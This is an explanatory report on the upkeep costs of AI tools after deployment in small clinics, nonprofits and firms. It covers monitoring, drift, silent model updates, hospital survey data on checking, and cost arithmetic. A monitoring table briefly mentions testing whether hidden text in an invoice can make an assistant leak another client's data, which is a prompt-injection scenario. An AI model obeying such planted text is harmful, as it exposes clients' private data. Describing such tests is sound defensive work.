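# The cost of maintaining AI after deployment, and its effect on safety in clinics, nonprofits and small firms

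## What has to be maintained after an AI tool goes live?

Maintenance is all the work an AI tool needs after an organisation starts to use it: monitoring the tool, correcting faults, retesting it after changes, installing security patches, supporting users and eventually retiring it. This work is split between the vendor, the company that sells or supplies the tool, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The vendor may build on a model from a frontier laboratory, a company that develops the most capable general AI models. The tool then depends on three organisations, and only the deployer sees it in daily use.

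Some deployers can assign staff to this work, but an under-resourced organisation has no dedicated staff or budget line for checking the AI it uses. Many nonprofits and small firms may fit that description, and so may US community health centers (clinics, usually federally funded, that serve patients regardless of ability to pay) and critical access hospitals (small, usually rural hospitals with a special federal payment status).

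### Two years with an AI scribe

This section follows an invented clinic, with five clinicians and a practice manager, through the first two years after it buys an AI scribe. The scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the visit note for the clinician to edit and sign. The events of those two years are ordinary, and researchers have studied several of them.

Before relying on the scribe, the clinic should find out how well it works there through local validation, which means testing a tool on the deployer's own cases, before or during use. The test needs reference answers, which are correct results established independently of the tool. For a scribe, this might be a note the clinician writes before looking at the draft. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) suggests doing this for about one note in twenty.

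Even a new AI scribe makes errors that the clinic has to find. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes the scribes produced. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. One wrote cetirizine, an antihistamine, in place of Cetraben, a skin cream. The rate fell to 24.8% when the researchers excluded invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented. The study used recorded and scripted consultations with no real patients, so the figures describe the products rather than any clinic's live practice.

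The failure count also depends heavily on the reviewer's standard. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict reviewing instruction with a lenient one on a fifth of the notes, the share of notes with a failure rose from 28% to 97%. A clinic that wants to know whether its scribe is getting worse therefore has to keep its reviewing standard the same. If the clinician checking notes in September passes errors that the one in March would have flagged, the clinic will record an improvement even if the scribe hasn't changed.

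Four months in, the manager switches to a shorter note template. This may do no harm, since one product in the audit had almost the same failure rate with its detailed template (0.447 verified failures per note) as with its short one (0.461). But with both templates, that product also left out diagnoses the clinician had spoken aloud. Nobody can tell by looking at a template which headings will be left empty, so the clinic has to try it on a few cases first.

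In the ninth month the underlying model changes, and nobody tells the clinic. An unannounced update is a change the vendor makes to a tool or its underlying model without telling the deployer. These changes can be hard to detect from outside. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model providers. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version a general name currently points to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. A provider can also keep the same model but change the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each request), the safety filters or the rules that route requests between models. Abraham and Bucknall count an update as silent when the provider doesn't disclose it publicly. A clinic can also miss a disclosed update,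 because the vendor may see the notice in the model provider's changelog and not pass it on. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three scribes.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research showing that silent updates often make existing prompts perform worse, and notes that software developers tend to find out afterwards. A known or suspected change calls for revalidation, which means repeating the validation and comparing the results. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of test cases and running it whenever the model version, the prompt template or the document collection changes substantially. The wording of the outputs may differ between runs, so the tester looks for new factual errors, leaks of private data and weakened refusals.

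Early in the second year, two clinicians leave and two arrive. The new clinicians have to learn what mistakes the AI scribe tends to make, which are unlike a human typist's. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a cardiology clinic, describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. That error is obvious, but a new clinician could more easily sign a note like one in the audit by Fox and colleagues, which recorded half the paracetamol dose the clinician had given.

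The clinic's tablets then need a security patch. Delaying it would leave a known vulnerability open, but if the manager installs it, the patch might change how the tablets process sound and slightly alter the audio the scribe receives. Routine IT work can therefore create a reason to recheck the scribe's notes.

The contract comes up for renewal at the end of the second year. To decide whether to renew, the manager needs someone to have kept records of how many errors the clinicians found, how long corrections took and who still uses the scribe. Perhaps two of the five clinicians have gone back to typing. This is attrition, which means that users stop using a tool that is still available. Abandonment means that a developer, vendor or deployer stops supporting or offering the tool. If the clinic decides to leave, retiring the scribe takes further work, such as exporting notes, closing accounts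 and confirming that the vendor has deleted the recordings.

### Monitoring and drift

Monitoring means measuring a tool repeatedly while it is in use, so that someone can act when it changes. A log that nobody reads does not qualify. The clinic can learn from local validation how good the scribe was during the first month, but it needs monitoring to detect later changes.

One reason the answer may change is drift, which takes two forms. The inputs may change, as when the clinic starts to see more Portuguese-speaking patients or moves to a noisier building. Or the relation between inputs and correct answers may change. Suppose an insurer starts requiring every note to give the reason for a referral. The consultations are the same, but a note that was correct last year is now incomplete. In statistical notation, with x for the input and y for the correct answer, the change of patients alters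 P(x), the mix of cases the tool receives, and the insurer's rule alters P(y | x), the correct answer for a given case.

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists causes of drift in hospital imaging that roughly follow this distinction. New patient populations and scanners change the images, while new diagnostic criteria and reporting standards change what counts as a correct reading. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Postharvest Food Safety Control of Animal-Source Foods*, AI-supported controls in food production may also drift when suppliers, the season, the lighting or the operators change, and a small meat processor could see all of these changes in a year.

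The distinction affects what a deployer has to pay for. It can often spot changed inputs cheaply, by counting languages, ages or recording lengths, without knowing any correct answers. To spot a changed relation, it needs new reference answers, which take skilled people time to produce. The article on chest X-rays suggests, for example, that radiologists report a random selection of the films that the AI has labelled normal. An unannounced update changes the tool and not the cases, so it isn't drift under this definition, and counting inputs won't reveal it.

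### Why machine learning needs more upkeep than ordinary software

The idea that machine learning carries an unusual maintenance burden goes back to *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* by Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), who presented a short version at a workshop in 2014. Ward Cunningham had introduced the term "technical debt" in 1992 to describe how shortcuts in software engineering save time at first but create more work later. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and others of their own. Programmers write down what ordinary software should do, but a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, so it can go wrong when the data change even if nobody has touched the code. Its parts are also hard to isolate, because altering one input can shift the weight the model gives to all the others.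 The paper calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a data source has long supplied values that are slightly off, the model has probably adapted to the error, and correcting the source without warning will make its predictions less accurate. Tests before release cannot anticipate all these problems, so the paper recommends live monitoring.

The authors all worked at Google and wrote from experience with live systems. They made their argument without cost figures and conceded that technical debt has no strict metric to track over time. Their evidence also applies less directly to a small clinic, which owns none of the scribe's code and cannot clean it up. But the clinic still depends on data and upstream suppliers, usually with less information about either than a Google engineer would have had.

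### Six categories of monitoring

If monitoring is necessary, someone has to decide what to measure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) offers six categories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025: one for federal experts, one for experts from universities, civil society and industry, and a larger one for NIST's AI Consortium. The report gives the total attendance as over 250, but its counts for the three events (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted participants' comments and excerpts from the papers into the categories. The report does not count small organisations separately among the participants, so the examples below are illustrations and do not come from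 NIST.

| Category | What it asks | Example in a small organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the tool still work as intended? | A clinic compares a sample of drafted notes with independently written ones every month. |
| Operational | Is the service steady? | A food bank logs each time its enquiry chatbot is down or slow on a distribution day. |
| Human factors | Is the tool transparent to the people who use it, and is its output good? | A legal-aid charity tracks how often caseworkers correct AI-translated letters before sending them. |
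| Security | Is the tool open to attack or misuse? | A bookkeeping firm tests whether hidden text in an invoice can make its assistant reveal another client's data. |
| Compliance | Does the tool follow the laws and rules that apply? | A counselling service checks that its vendor still deletes recordings on the agreed date. |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the tool promote human flourishing? | A housing charity checks each year whether its ranking tool pushes people with little English down the waiting list. |

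For the scribe, functionality and human factors matter most, because a drafting error causes harm through a note that a clinician has signed. Functionality is also hard to measure without reference answers, and Rao and colleagues report that in live use these are often late, expensive or unavailable. Workshop participants named money and qualified staff among the general barriers to monitoring. The workshops did not settle when an AI feature inside a commercial product is too marginal to need monitoring, a question small organisations face constantly. A firm whose accounting software gains an AI assistant overnight has to answer it without a standard to consult. The six categories cover only measurement, so once the clinic knows that its scribe drops diagnoses, someone still has to get the fault fixed.

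### From upkeep cost to harm

The claim that upkeep cost is a neglected factor in AI safety depends on four steps: upkeep costs money, organisations that lack the money skip the work, failures then go unnoticed, and those failures harm people. The argument is plausible, but each step needs its own evidence, because one can be true when the next is false.

Even when upkeep is expensive, the vendor may still do it, or a conscientious manager may do it in the evenings. An organisation may also skip it and be lucky enough to avoid a failure. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes loss of accuracy over time as a potential risk that is not inevitable. It cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations, and it warns against reading that figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. The third link contains two claims, that a failure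 occurs and that nobody notices it, and a clinician who reads each draft properly may notice the failure without any monitoring programme.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor and colleagues had physicians in a health system's pilot programme review 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes, and in 5.3% they found an error that they judged a risk of serious harm if left uncorrected. Because the physicians caught these errors, the results show how much depends on their review. The study did not measure how often errors get past review and harm patients.

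How often each step leads to the next matters as much as whether it ever does. If each of the three remaining steps follows half the time, this route leads to harm for one in eight organisations that cannot comfortably afford upkeep. If each step follows nine times in ten, it leads to harm for nearly three in four. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a strong finding about cost is, by itself, little evidence of how often harm follows.

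Harm could also come from tools that were poor to begin with, rather than from a lack of upkeep. The failures that Fox and colleagues counted occurred when the products were freshly tested, so they did not depend on drift or neglect. A tool that is poor on its first day can hurt people in a well-funded hospital too, and better monitoring might only document the harm. To show that upkeep reduces harm, a study would have to compare similar tools in similar settings, with and without that work.

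Few studies follow AI tools in live use, even in hospitals. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for peer-reviewed evidence on what happens to clinical AI after its development, and included 18 studies. Only some of them followed tools in live use, and their evidence came mostly from high-income settings and skewed towards radiology. Studies in radiology departments can show that a deployed tool drifts and that monitoring detects the drift. Finding out whether a five-clinician practice or a food bank would have skipped that monitoring, and what would have happened as a result, requires evidence from organisations of that size.

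## How do clinics, nonprofits and small firms use AI, and who checks it?

Many surveys cover whether an organisation uses AI, but few cover whether anyone checks the tools after launch. The best of those few are of US hospitals. Each year the American Hospital Association (2026), a trade group, sends an information technology questionnaire to the chief executives of about 6,200 hospitals and asks that whoever knows most about the subject fill it in. A little over half of general hospitals reply. The questionnaire has included questions on AI since 2023 and on monitoring since 2024. A smaller survey covers community health centers. There is almost no evidence on whether other nonprofits and small firms check their AI tools.

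### Which hospitals use AI

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of US hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025, based on answers from 2,203 of them. Predictive AI, which estimates how likely something is, for example that a patient will develop sepsis or miss an appointment, was in use at 69% of hospitals. Generative AI, which writes text, was in use at 77%. The most common use was the AI scribe, which the invented clinic also paid for, and 73% of hospitals had one.

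Some of the recent growth comes from a change in what researchers counted. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024, but counted only tools built into the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. By the same measure, use roughly doubled to 61% in 2025.

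The share of hospitals using predictive AI inside the electronic health record seems to have fallen from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Hospitals are unlikely to have switched off that many models. The 2024 form also counted apps that open from the record, but the 2025 form has separate grids for tools inside and outside the record, so some hospitals may have listed the same model in a different place. The 71% also excludes hospitals that answered "don't know", whereas Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users.

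Richwine and colleagues give no figures for checking, so the newest national figures on monitoring date from 2024. Those figures describe predictive models, but the tool hospitals now use most is generative. The 2026 questionnaire has separate questions about evaluating generative tools, and its results should eventually show how many hospitals monitor their scribes.

### Two readings of the same answers

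In 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI reported that they evaluated or monitored at least a few of their models after launch, including 58% that did so for all or most of them. Another 18% didn't know, and about 3% reported doing it for none. These figures come from a federal brief on the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

According to the same brief, 80% of hospitals tested models for accuracy on their own data in 2023, and 73% tested them for bias, meaning whether a model works worse for some groups of patients. Paige Nong, a health-policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and four colleagues analysed the same survey for the journal *Health Affairs* and found much lower rates, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, as McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*.

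Most of the gap probably comes from how many of its models a hospital had to have evaluated to be counted in each analysis. Hospitals could answer that they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models, or that they didn't know. The brief's higher figures include any hospital that had evaluated at least a few. If only "all" and "most" count, the brief's figures for 2023 fall to 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applied that stricter cutoff to the 2023 answers and found 62.6% for accuracy and 45% for bias. The results from Nong's team are so close to these that they almost certainly used the same cutoff. Consistent with this, Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) quotes their paper as finding that fewer than half of hospitals "systematically evaluated models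 for bias".

| Analysis | Survey year | What counts as checking | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal brief | 2023 | At least a few models | 80% | 73% | Not asked |
| Federal brief | 2023 | All or most models | 63% | 44% | Not asked |
| Nong's team | 2023 | Probably all or most models | 61% | 44% | Not asked |
| Huang and colleagues | 2023 | All or most models | 62.6% | 45% | Not asked |
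| Federal brief | 2024 | At least a few models | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Federal brief | 2024 | All or most models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Everson and colleagues | 2024 | All or most models | 65.6% | 52.9% | 53.3% |

Missing and "don't know" answers probably account for only a percentage point or two of the 2023 gap. Which hospitals were included may matter more in 2024, when Everson and colleagues' figures are about five points below the brief's even though both use the stricter cutoff. Everson and colleagues also counted hospitals whose only predictive models are outside the electronic health record, and those hospitals may check their models less.

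The *Health Affairs* paper's headline figure of 44% of hospitals testing for bias leaves out those that tested only some or a few of their models. Another 29% of hospitals did that, so about half of the remaining 56% had done some testing. The stricter count is still more useful for judging safety than one that includes them, because a hospital that tests two of its ten models has left eight unchecked. Neither count reflects how many patients each model affects.

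### The gap between rich and poor hospitals

Hospitals with more money and a parent organisation are more likely to use predictive AI and to check it. The table gives the 2024 figures from the federal brief. The monitoring column covers only hospitals that use predictive AI. It must use the stricter measure, because its figures are too low to average 79%.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Users that monitor all or most models |
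|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 65% |
| Medium (100 to 399 beds) | 80% | 61% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 53% |
| Urban | 81% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 51% |
| Critical access | 50% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 61% |

System membership makes a much larger difference than size or location, and the gap in accuracy testing between system members and independents grew in a year. The share that tested all or most of their models rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independents.

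System hospitals that use predictive AI are more likely to monitor it. But patients are still somewhat more likely to encounter poorly monitored predictive AI in a system hospital, because so few independent hospitals use it. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate that about 23% of all independent hospitals use predictive AI without reporting that they monitor most of it, compared with about 33% of system members.

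Poorer hospitals have "two bad choices", Nong told the health-policy podcast Tradeoffs in *Lots of hospitals using AI few testing for bias* (2025). They can use tools that they cannot validate, or they can avoid AI and lose whatever it might have done for their patients. Many of them chose to go without AI in 2023 and 2024.

The gap in AI use between hospitals may be narrowing with generative AI. In 2025, after Richwine and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, hospitals in health systems were 24 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive AI, but only 16 points more likely to use generative AI. Critical access hospitals lagged by 8 points on predictive AI and showed no significant lag on generative AI. An AI scribe depends less on well-structured patient data than a sepsis model does, so a small hospital can adopt one more easily. Low use has limited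 patients' exposure to AI at poorer hospitals, but it will stop protecting them if use spreads faster than checking.

Some evidence suggests that hospitals adopt AI before they have thorough checks in place. Everson and colleagues looked at three practices, testing for accuracy, testing for bias and monitoring after launch, and counted a practice only if it covered most or all of a hospital's predictive models. Among hospitals with predictive models, 32.6% had none of the three practices and 46.7% had all of them. Among hospitals that either had generative AI already or planned to get it within a year, those with all three practices were 12 percentage points less likely to have it already than those with only one. The most careful hospitals may have moved more slowly. Adoption also varied greatly by record vendor. Hospitals that used Epic, the market leader, were 22 percentage points more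 likely than customers of Oracle, a competitor, to have generative AI or plan to get it within a year. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show that weak checking leads to early adoption, or that vendors cause either.

The survey doesn't establish why hospitals skip checks. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons that Nong's team thought possible: cost, too little technical capacity, no financial incentive, and beliefs that the harms are small or that nobody requires the work. Hospitals with high operating margins tested more often, as one would expect if cost mattered. But hospitals that built their own models also tested more often. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* quotes the researchers as attributing this to expertise,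 since building and testing a model take similar skills. Rich hospitals also tend to have more experts, so it's hard to separate the two explanations.

Hospitals also check some kinds of tool more than others. In 2023, hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report local evaluation than hospitals that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Among hospitals that use predictive AI, billing has since been the fastest-growing use, rising from 36% to 61% in a year, while scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. Nong told Tradeoffs that she doesn't take her results as a sign of major clinical risk, because hospitals have quality staff and lawyers who oversee clinical care. She worries more about scheduling and billing, which have no comparable oversight.

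The Association of Health Care Journalists describes how clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco examined a scheduling tool that double-booked the slots of patients it predicted would miss appointments. The predictions were based partly on ethnicity, body mass index and financial class. If both patients turned up, each got less time with the clinician. The health system decided to offer likely absentees flexible times, telehealth visits and help with transport or childcare instead. But it is a large academic organisation, and a small hospital with the same tool might have nobody to question how it chose which patients to double-book.

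### Community health centers and small practices

Community health centers are closer in size to the organisations this report is about. *Health Information Technology and Data Needs Assessment* (Hurlbert and Flowers, 2025) reports a survey of these centers, conducted for their national association in the summer of 2024. It found that 19% used generative AI and another 33% planned to within twelve months, so the 19% is probably well out of date. It also found that 77% used no predictive models.

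Hurlbert and Flowers asked whether centers had the resources to evaluate predictive models, but did not report whether any center had evaluated one. Only 32% agreed that they had enough resources, while 56% disagreed and the rest weren't sure. The cost of evaluating tools was an obstacle for 91%, and a lack of capacity to manage them was an obstacle for 90%. In each case, more than half called it a major challenge. Most (67%) also said that vendors don't provide the information centers need to make decisions about the tools.

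These answers support the idea that small health organisations struggle to afford checking AI, but they are only opinions, since most of the centers had not yet had to do it. The centers worried more about the price of the tools themselves, which 81% called a major challenge. In 2024, many centers seem to have ruled out AI because of its cost before they had to consider upkeep.

The problem may also be worse than the survey suggests. Only 349 of 1,496 centers (23%) replied, and they may have been better staffed than most. The median respondent had four full-time-equivalent staff supporting health IT, while the median for all centers was about two IT staff in federal data for 2023. The two counts may define IT staff differently, but a center with two IT staff is unlikely to assign one of them to audit an AI scribe.

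86% of centers said they would be comfortable relying on their record vendor's assessment of a predictive model, and 83% said the same of their own staff's, a difference within the survey's margin of error. A center that relies on its vendor's assessment is trusting the company that sold it the model. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes one source of outside help, the Health AI Partnership's pilot for four health centers and a community hospital.

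There is even less evidence on small private practices, like the five-clinician clinic. Everson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 31% of family physicians used AI for clerical work, and another in which 21% of physicians used it for documentation. Both surveys asked individual doctors about their own use, so they don't show how many practices have someone compare the notes with a reference answer.

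### Other nonprofits and small firms

Around two-thirds of the hospitals in these surveys are nonprofits. In 2024, 80% of nonprofit hospitals used predictive AI, and 56% of those reported monitoring all or most of their models. Fewer for-profit hospitals used it (69%), but far more of those that did reported this level of monitoring (81%). Government hospitals were lowest on both (44% and 48%). These figures are a poor guide to food banks or legal-aid charities, because a nonprofit hospital may employ thousands of people. A small charity has more in common with a health center that has two IT staff.

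No national survey appears to measure what share of their AI tools small charities or small firms recheck after launch. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, which helps show how widely the technology has spread. But the statistics don't show whether a bookkeeping firm that answers yes reviews every output or none.

Monitoring falls from 65% at large hospitals to 53% at small ones, so it is reasonable to guess that it is lower still at a firm with ten employees, but we can't tell from the hospital data how much lower. Even a small hospital has clinical staff with a professional duty to notice errors, and its respondent could at least say which models it uses. A firm whose accounting software gained an AI assistant overnight might not count itself as an AI user at all. A survey of small firms would have to ask first which of their everyday software now contains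 AI, and then who checks its output.

### What "yes, we monitor" can mean

Everything above about checking is self-reported, so the wording of the question matters. The American Hospital Association asks in its 2026 form what share of a hospital's models have undergone "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring of accuracy, bias or impact", using data from the hospital or its health system. It doesn't ask how often hospitals do this, what result would count as a failure, whether anyone has a budget for the work, or what happened after a bad result.

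A hospital that measured its sepsis model once, a month after launch, can therefore give the same answer as one that measures it every week. Only the second hospital is monitoring its model in this report's sense of the word. The word "impact" was added after the 2024 form and widens the question further. A hospital that tracks how many minutes its AI scribe saves could reasonably answer yes even if it has never checked the notes for errors.

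The phrase about the health system probably favours hospitals that belong to one. A rural hospital in a large system can report that its models have been evaluated even if all the data came from a teaching hospital in a distant city with different patients. An independent hospital has only its own data. Some of the 24-point difference in monitoring between system members and independents may come from this wording rather than from more checking at each site.

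The person who answers the national survey for a hospital, typically the chief information officer, may not know how its AI is checked. In 2024, 66% of hospitals named a dedicated committee as accountable for evaluating predictive AI and 60% named department heads, but only 41% named IT staff. Nearly three-quarters named more than one accountable body. A chief information officer could easily miss an audit that the radiologists run themselves, or assume that a committee has done work it only discussed. Before the national survey, Nong interviewed data leaders at 13 academic medical centers. The arrangements ranged from a standing committee that reviewed every tool to a single person who decided what to use, and centers at either extreme could truthfully report that somebody was accountable.

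A "yes" is still some evidence that a check took place, because a well-informed person believed it had, and 18% of hospitals with predictive AI answered "don't know" when they could have said "yes". A survey could find out whether the check counted as monitoring by asking when the most recent one was done, what it found and who received the result.

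## What does upkeep cost, and why do small organisations pay more per use?

A hospital that monitors its AI may not know how much that work costs. Hosting and licences are billed, but most of the other upkeep costs are existing staff's time, such as when clinicians correct drafts or a manager reads the vendor's update notices. Some of these costs stay roughly fixed however often people use the tool, while others rise with every use. Small organisations pay more per use mainly because of the fixed costs.

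| Part of upkeep | How the cost behaves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Grows with use | Someone has to read and correct each output. |
| Monitoring | Mostly fixed | A quiet clinic needs about as large a sample as a busy one to notice a failure. |
| Revalidation | Fixed for each change | The vendor decides how often the tool changes. |
| Hosting and licences | Depends on the contract | A flat subscription is fixed, but a charge per user or per draft grows. |
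| Patching | Mostly fixed | IT staff test a patch once for each type of device. |
| Support and training | Grows with the number of users | Each new member of staff has to learn the tool's typical mistakes. |
| Retirement | Mostly fixed, paid once | Closing accounts and exporting records takes a similar effort at any size. |

Paying per draft can become expensive when staff use few of the drafts. Healthcare Innovation's *How Are CMIOs Assessing ROI of AI Projects?* quotes Mishuris, of the health system Mass General Brigham, on a tool that drafts responses inside Epic's record software. The health system paid for every draft, but staff used only about 5% to 10% of them, so each used draft cost 10 to 20 times the price per draft. Mass General Brigham moved the tool from doctors and nurses to front-desk staff, who used it only a little more. This kind of pricing doesn't in itself make each use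 more expensive for a small practice than for a large one.

### Spreading a fixed cost

A simple formula separates the two kinds of cost:

cost per use = F/N + v

F is the fixed yearly cost, N is the number of uses in a year and v is the cost of each use. As N grows, F/N shrinks and v stays the same.

Suppose the five-clinician clinic with the AI scribe produces 20,000 notes a year, and its manager spends 150 hours a year sampling notes, retesting the scribe after updates and dealing with the vendor. At US$50 an hour, F is US$7,500, or about 38 cents a note. A group practice that spends the same 150 hours on 400,000 notes pays less than 2 cents a note. Clinicians in both practices also spend a minute correcting each draft, at a cost of US$2. In total, the small clinic pays about US$2.38 a note and the large one about US$2.02.

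These numbers are invented, but they show what the size penalty depends on. The small clinic's fixed cost per note is 20 times as high, yet its total cost per note is only about 18% higher because reviewing the drafts costs far more than everything else. Fixed and variable costs per note are equal when N = F/v, which here is 3,750 notes a year. Well below that volume, fixed costs dominate, and each lost use noticeably raises the cost of those that remain. A small organisation well above it pays nearly the same per use as a large one. A real group practice would have more templates and sites to maintain, so its F would be higher than the clinic's, though probably not 20 times higher.

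### The upkeep of a stroke model

In the most detailed published example, most of the cost is fixed. Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, estimated what a hospital would pay to build and run its own AI tool for detecting large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries, on CT scans. Their costing method, also called FLARE, multiplies the minutes each step of care takes by the cost per minute of the staff or equipment involved. Because the times vary, a radiologist at a Calgary hospital gave a minimum, a most likely and a maximum time for each step, and the method averages the three.

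Running the tool would cost CAD 188,338 a year. Cloud hosting accounts for CAD 96,610 of this, and the other CAD 91,728 pays for one full-time machine-learning engineer to maintain the model, retrain it periodically and monitor the system. Developing the model would cost about CAD 29,800 in staff time, so a year of upkeep would cost more than six times as much. The development figure excludes computing, so the actual ratio would be slightly lower.

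Idoko and colleagues estimate that the tool would save CAD 54.65 per patient, mainly because specialists would spend less time interpreting scans. The table treats the whole CAD 188,338 as a fixed cost and compares it with those savings. It excludes development costs, so it applies from the second year onwards.

| Stroke cases a year | Upkeep per case | Yearly savings minus upkeep |
|---|---|---|
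| 1,000 | CAD 188 | −CAD 133,700 |
| 2,000 | CAD 94 | −CAD 79,000 |
| 5,000 | CAD 38 | +CAD 84,900 |
| 10,000 | CAD 19 | +CAD 358,200 |
| 50,000 | CAD 3.77 | +CAD 2,544,200 |

The savings cover the upkeep only above about 3,446 cases a year (188,338 divided by 54.65). Idoko and colleagues give a higher break-even point of 3,992 cases because they include the development cost in the first year. A hospital with 1,000 cases would lose money every year.

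Very few hospitals could reach these volumes. The paper treats 5,000 cases as typical, but that is roughly how many people have a stroke each year in the whole province of Alberta. A hospital with 200 cases would pay about CAD 940 a case for upkeep. Even at 5,000 cases, the paper's pessimistic scenario, in which the tool saves only about CAD 25 a patient, shows a loss throughout the first five years.

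Idoko and colleagues present these figures to demonstrate their method, not as exact costs. They modelled the service rather than measuring one in operation. They tested volumes from 1,000 to 10,000 cases, so the row for 50,000, ten times Alberta's yearly strokes, is an extrapolation. A service that large might well need a second engineer.

A small hospital might pay an engineer for just one day a week, but hosting costs are harder to cut. The software takes about two minutes to prepare and analyse a scan, so 1,000 cases a year would occupy it for only about 30 hours. But patients have strokes at all hours, so the hospital has to pay for a system that is always ready. Idoko and colleagues suggest reducing the cost with cheaper cloud configurations and shared processors.

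The figure of CAD 188 a case also leaves out v, because the paper counts the time spent verifying the AI's results as part of patient care. In the modelled workflow, a radiologist, a neurointerventional physician and a stroke neurologist verify the result for every patient. The estimate includes no money for radiologists to produce reference answers, for cover during the engineer's holidays or for retiring the tool.

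Most small hospitals would buy such a tool from a vendor, which could spread the cost of hosting and engineers over many customers. A small hospital's share of that saving would depend on the price it can negotiate. The hospital would still have fixed costs, since its staff would have to test the tool on local cases, read the update notices and patch the machines it runs on.

### When checking costs more than the tool

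Reviewing an AI tool's answers can cost far more than producing them. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda, who provide basic care with limited training. The researchers compared five language models' answers with those of local clinicians. A model's answer cost on average US$0.0035 in English and US$0.0044 in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. The researchers paid experts US$9.17 per assessment to score a sample of the answers on 11 criteria.

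Rutunda and colleagues then estimated what expert checking would cost in national use. They assumed that each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would ask one question every working day, and that a routine check would cost a tenth of what the study paid, or about 92 cents. Checking every answer would cost over US$13 million a year. Generating the same answers in Kinyarwanda would cost about US$63,000 at the study's prices.

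The total depends heavily on the assumption that a routine check costs a tenth as much as a research assessment. At the full price, the total would be over US$130 million, and each check would cost more than twice the US$3.80 that a nurse in the study received for answering a question from scratch. A routine check can be less thorough than a research assessment, so some discount is reasonable, but nobody has measured how large it should be.

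Almost all of this cost is v, so a district with 100 health workers would pay the same 92 cents a question as the whole country. Rutunda and colleagues conclude that experts can't check everything at this scale, and they call for automated evaluation. If experts checked one answer in twenty, the bill would fall to about US$650,000. Checking that sample could reveal that the model was getting worse, but it wouldn't protect patients whose answers weren't checked.

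Running costs from a live system are rarer. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a study of three Taiwanese hospitals where a language model drafts nurses' end-of-shift handover notes. The model cost US$1,871 to US$2,464 a month to run, or about US$22,000 to US$30,000 a year. It saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours of work a month. If the two monthly ranges cover the same hospitals and months, the software cost about US$2 to US$5 for each hour it saved.

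That low price covers only running the software. Nurses still had to inspect, correct and confirm the text before submitting it, and the study did not directly measure what monitoring required. A small hospital that budgeted US$30,000 for a similar system could easily leave out most of the upkeep costs.

### Who does the work

The Taiwanese system is one of 12 hospital deployments at the core of a review by Wang and Wang, who work at hospitals in Ningbo, China. They wanted to know what upkeep would mean for Chinese hospitals with few resources. They looked for AI in real use for documentation, scheduling, patient flow and similar tasks, so the core excludes diagnostic tools. For the core, they accepted only reports that described an activity or responsibility after launch and identified who carried it. The review includes 23 records, 15 of which cover the 12 core deployments. Most come from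 large teaching or specialist hospitals.

Wang and Wang sort the people who do the work into five groups: clinical and administrative staff, IT and data teams, management and finance, vendors, and regional or regulatory bodies. In many of the deployments, clinicians made the corrections. At UCI Health in California, researchers counted 1,804 word-level edits to AI drafts from 200 consultations, or about nine per consultation. The 73 clinicians involved changed medications, symptoms, diagnoses and orders. Nobody timed the edits, so Wang and Wang warn against converting them into hours.

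Other work went to people whose jobs had little to do with AI. At a government hospital in Southeast Asia, departmental representatives kept an information chatbot's content up to date on top of their existing duties. The implementation team handled approvals and training, and reassigned unused licences to people who wanted them.

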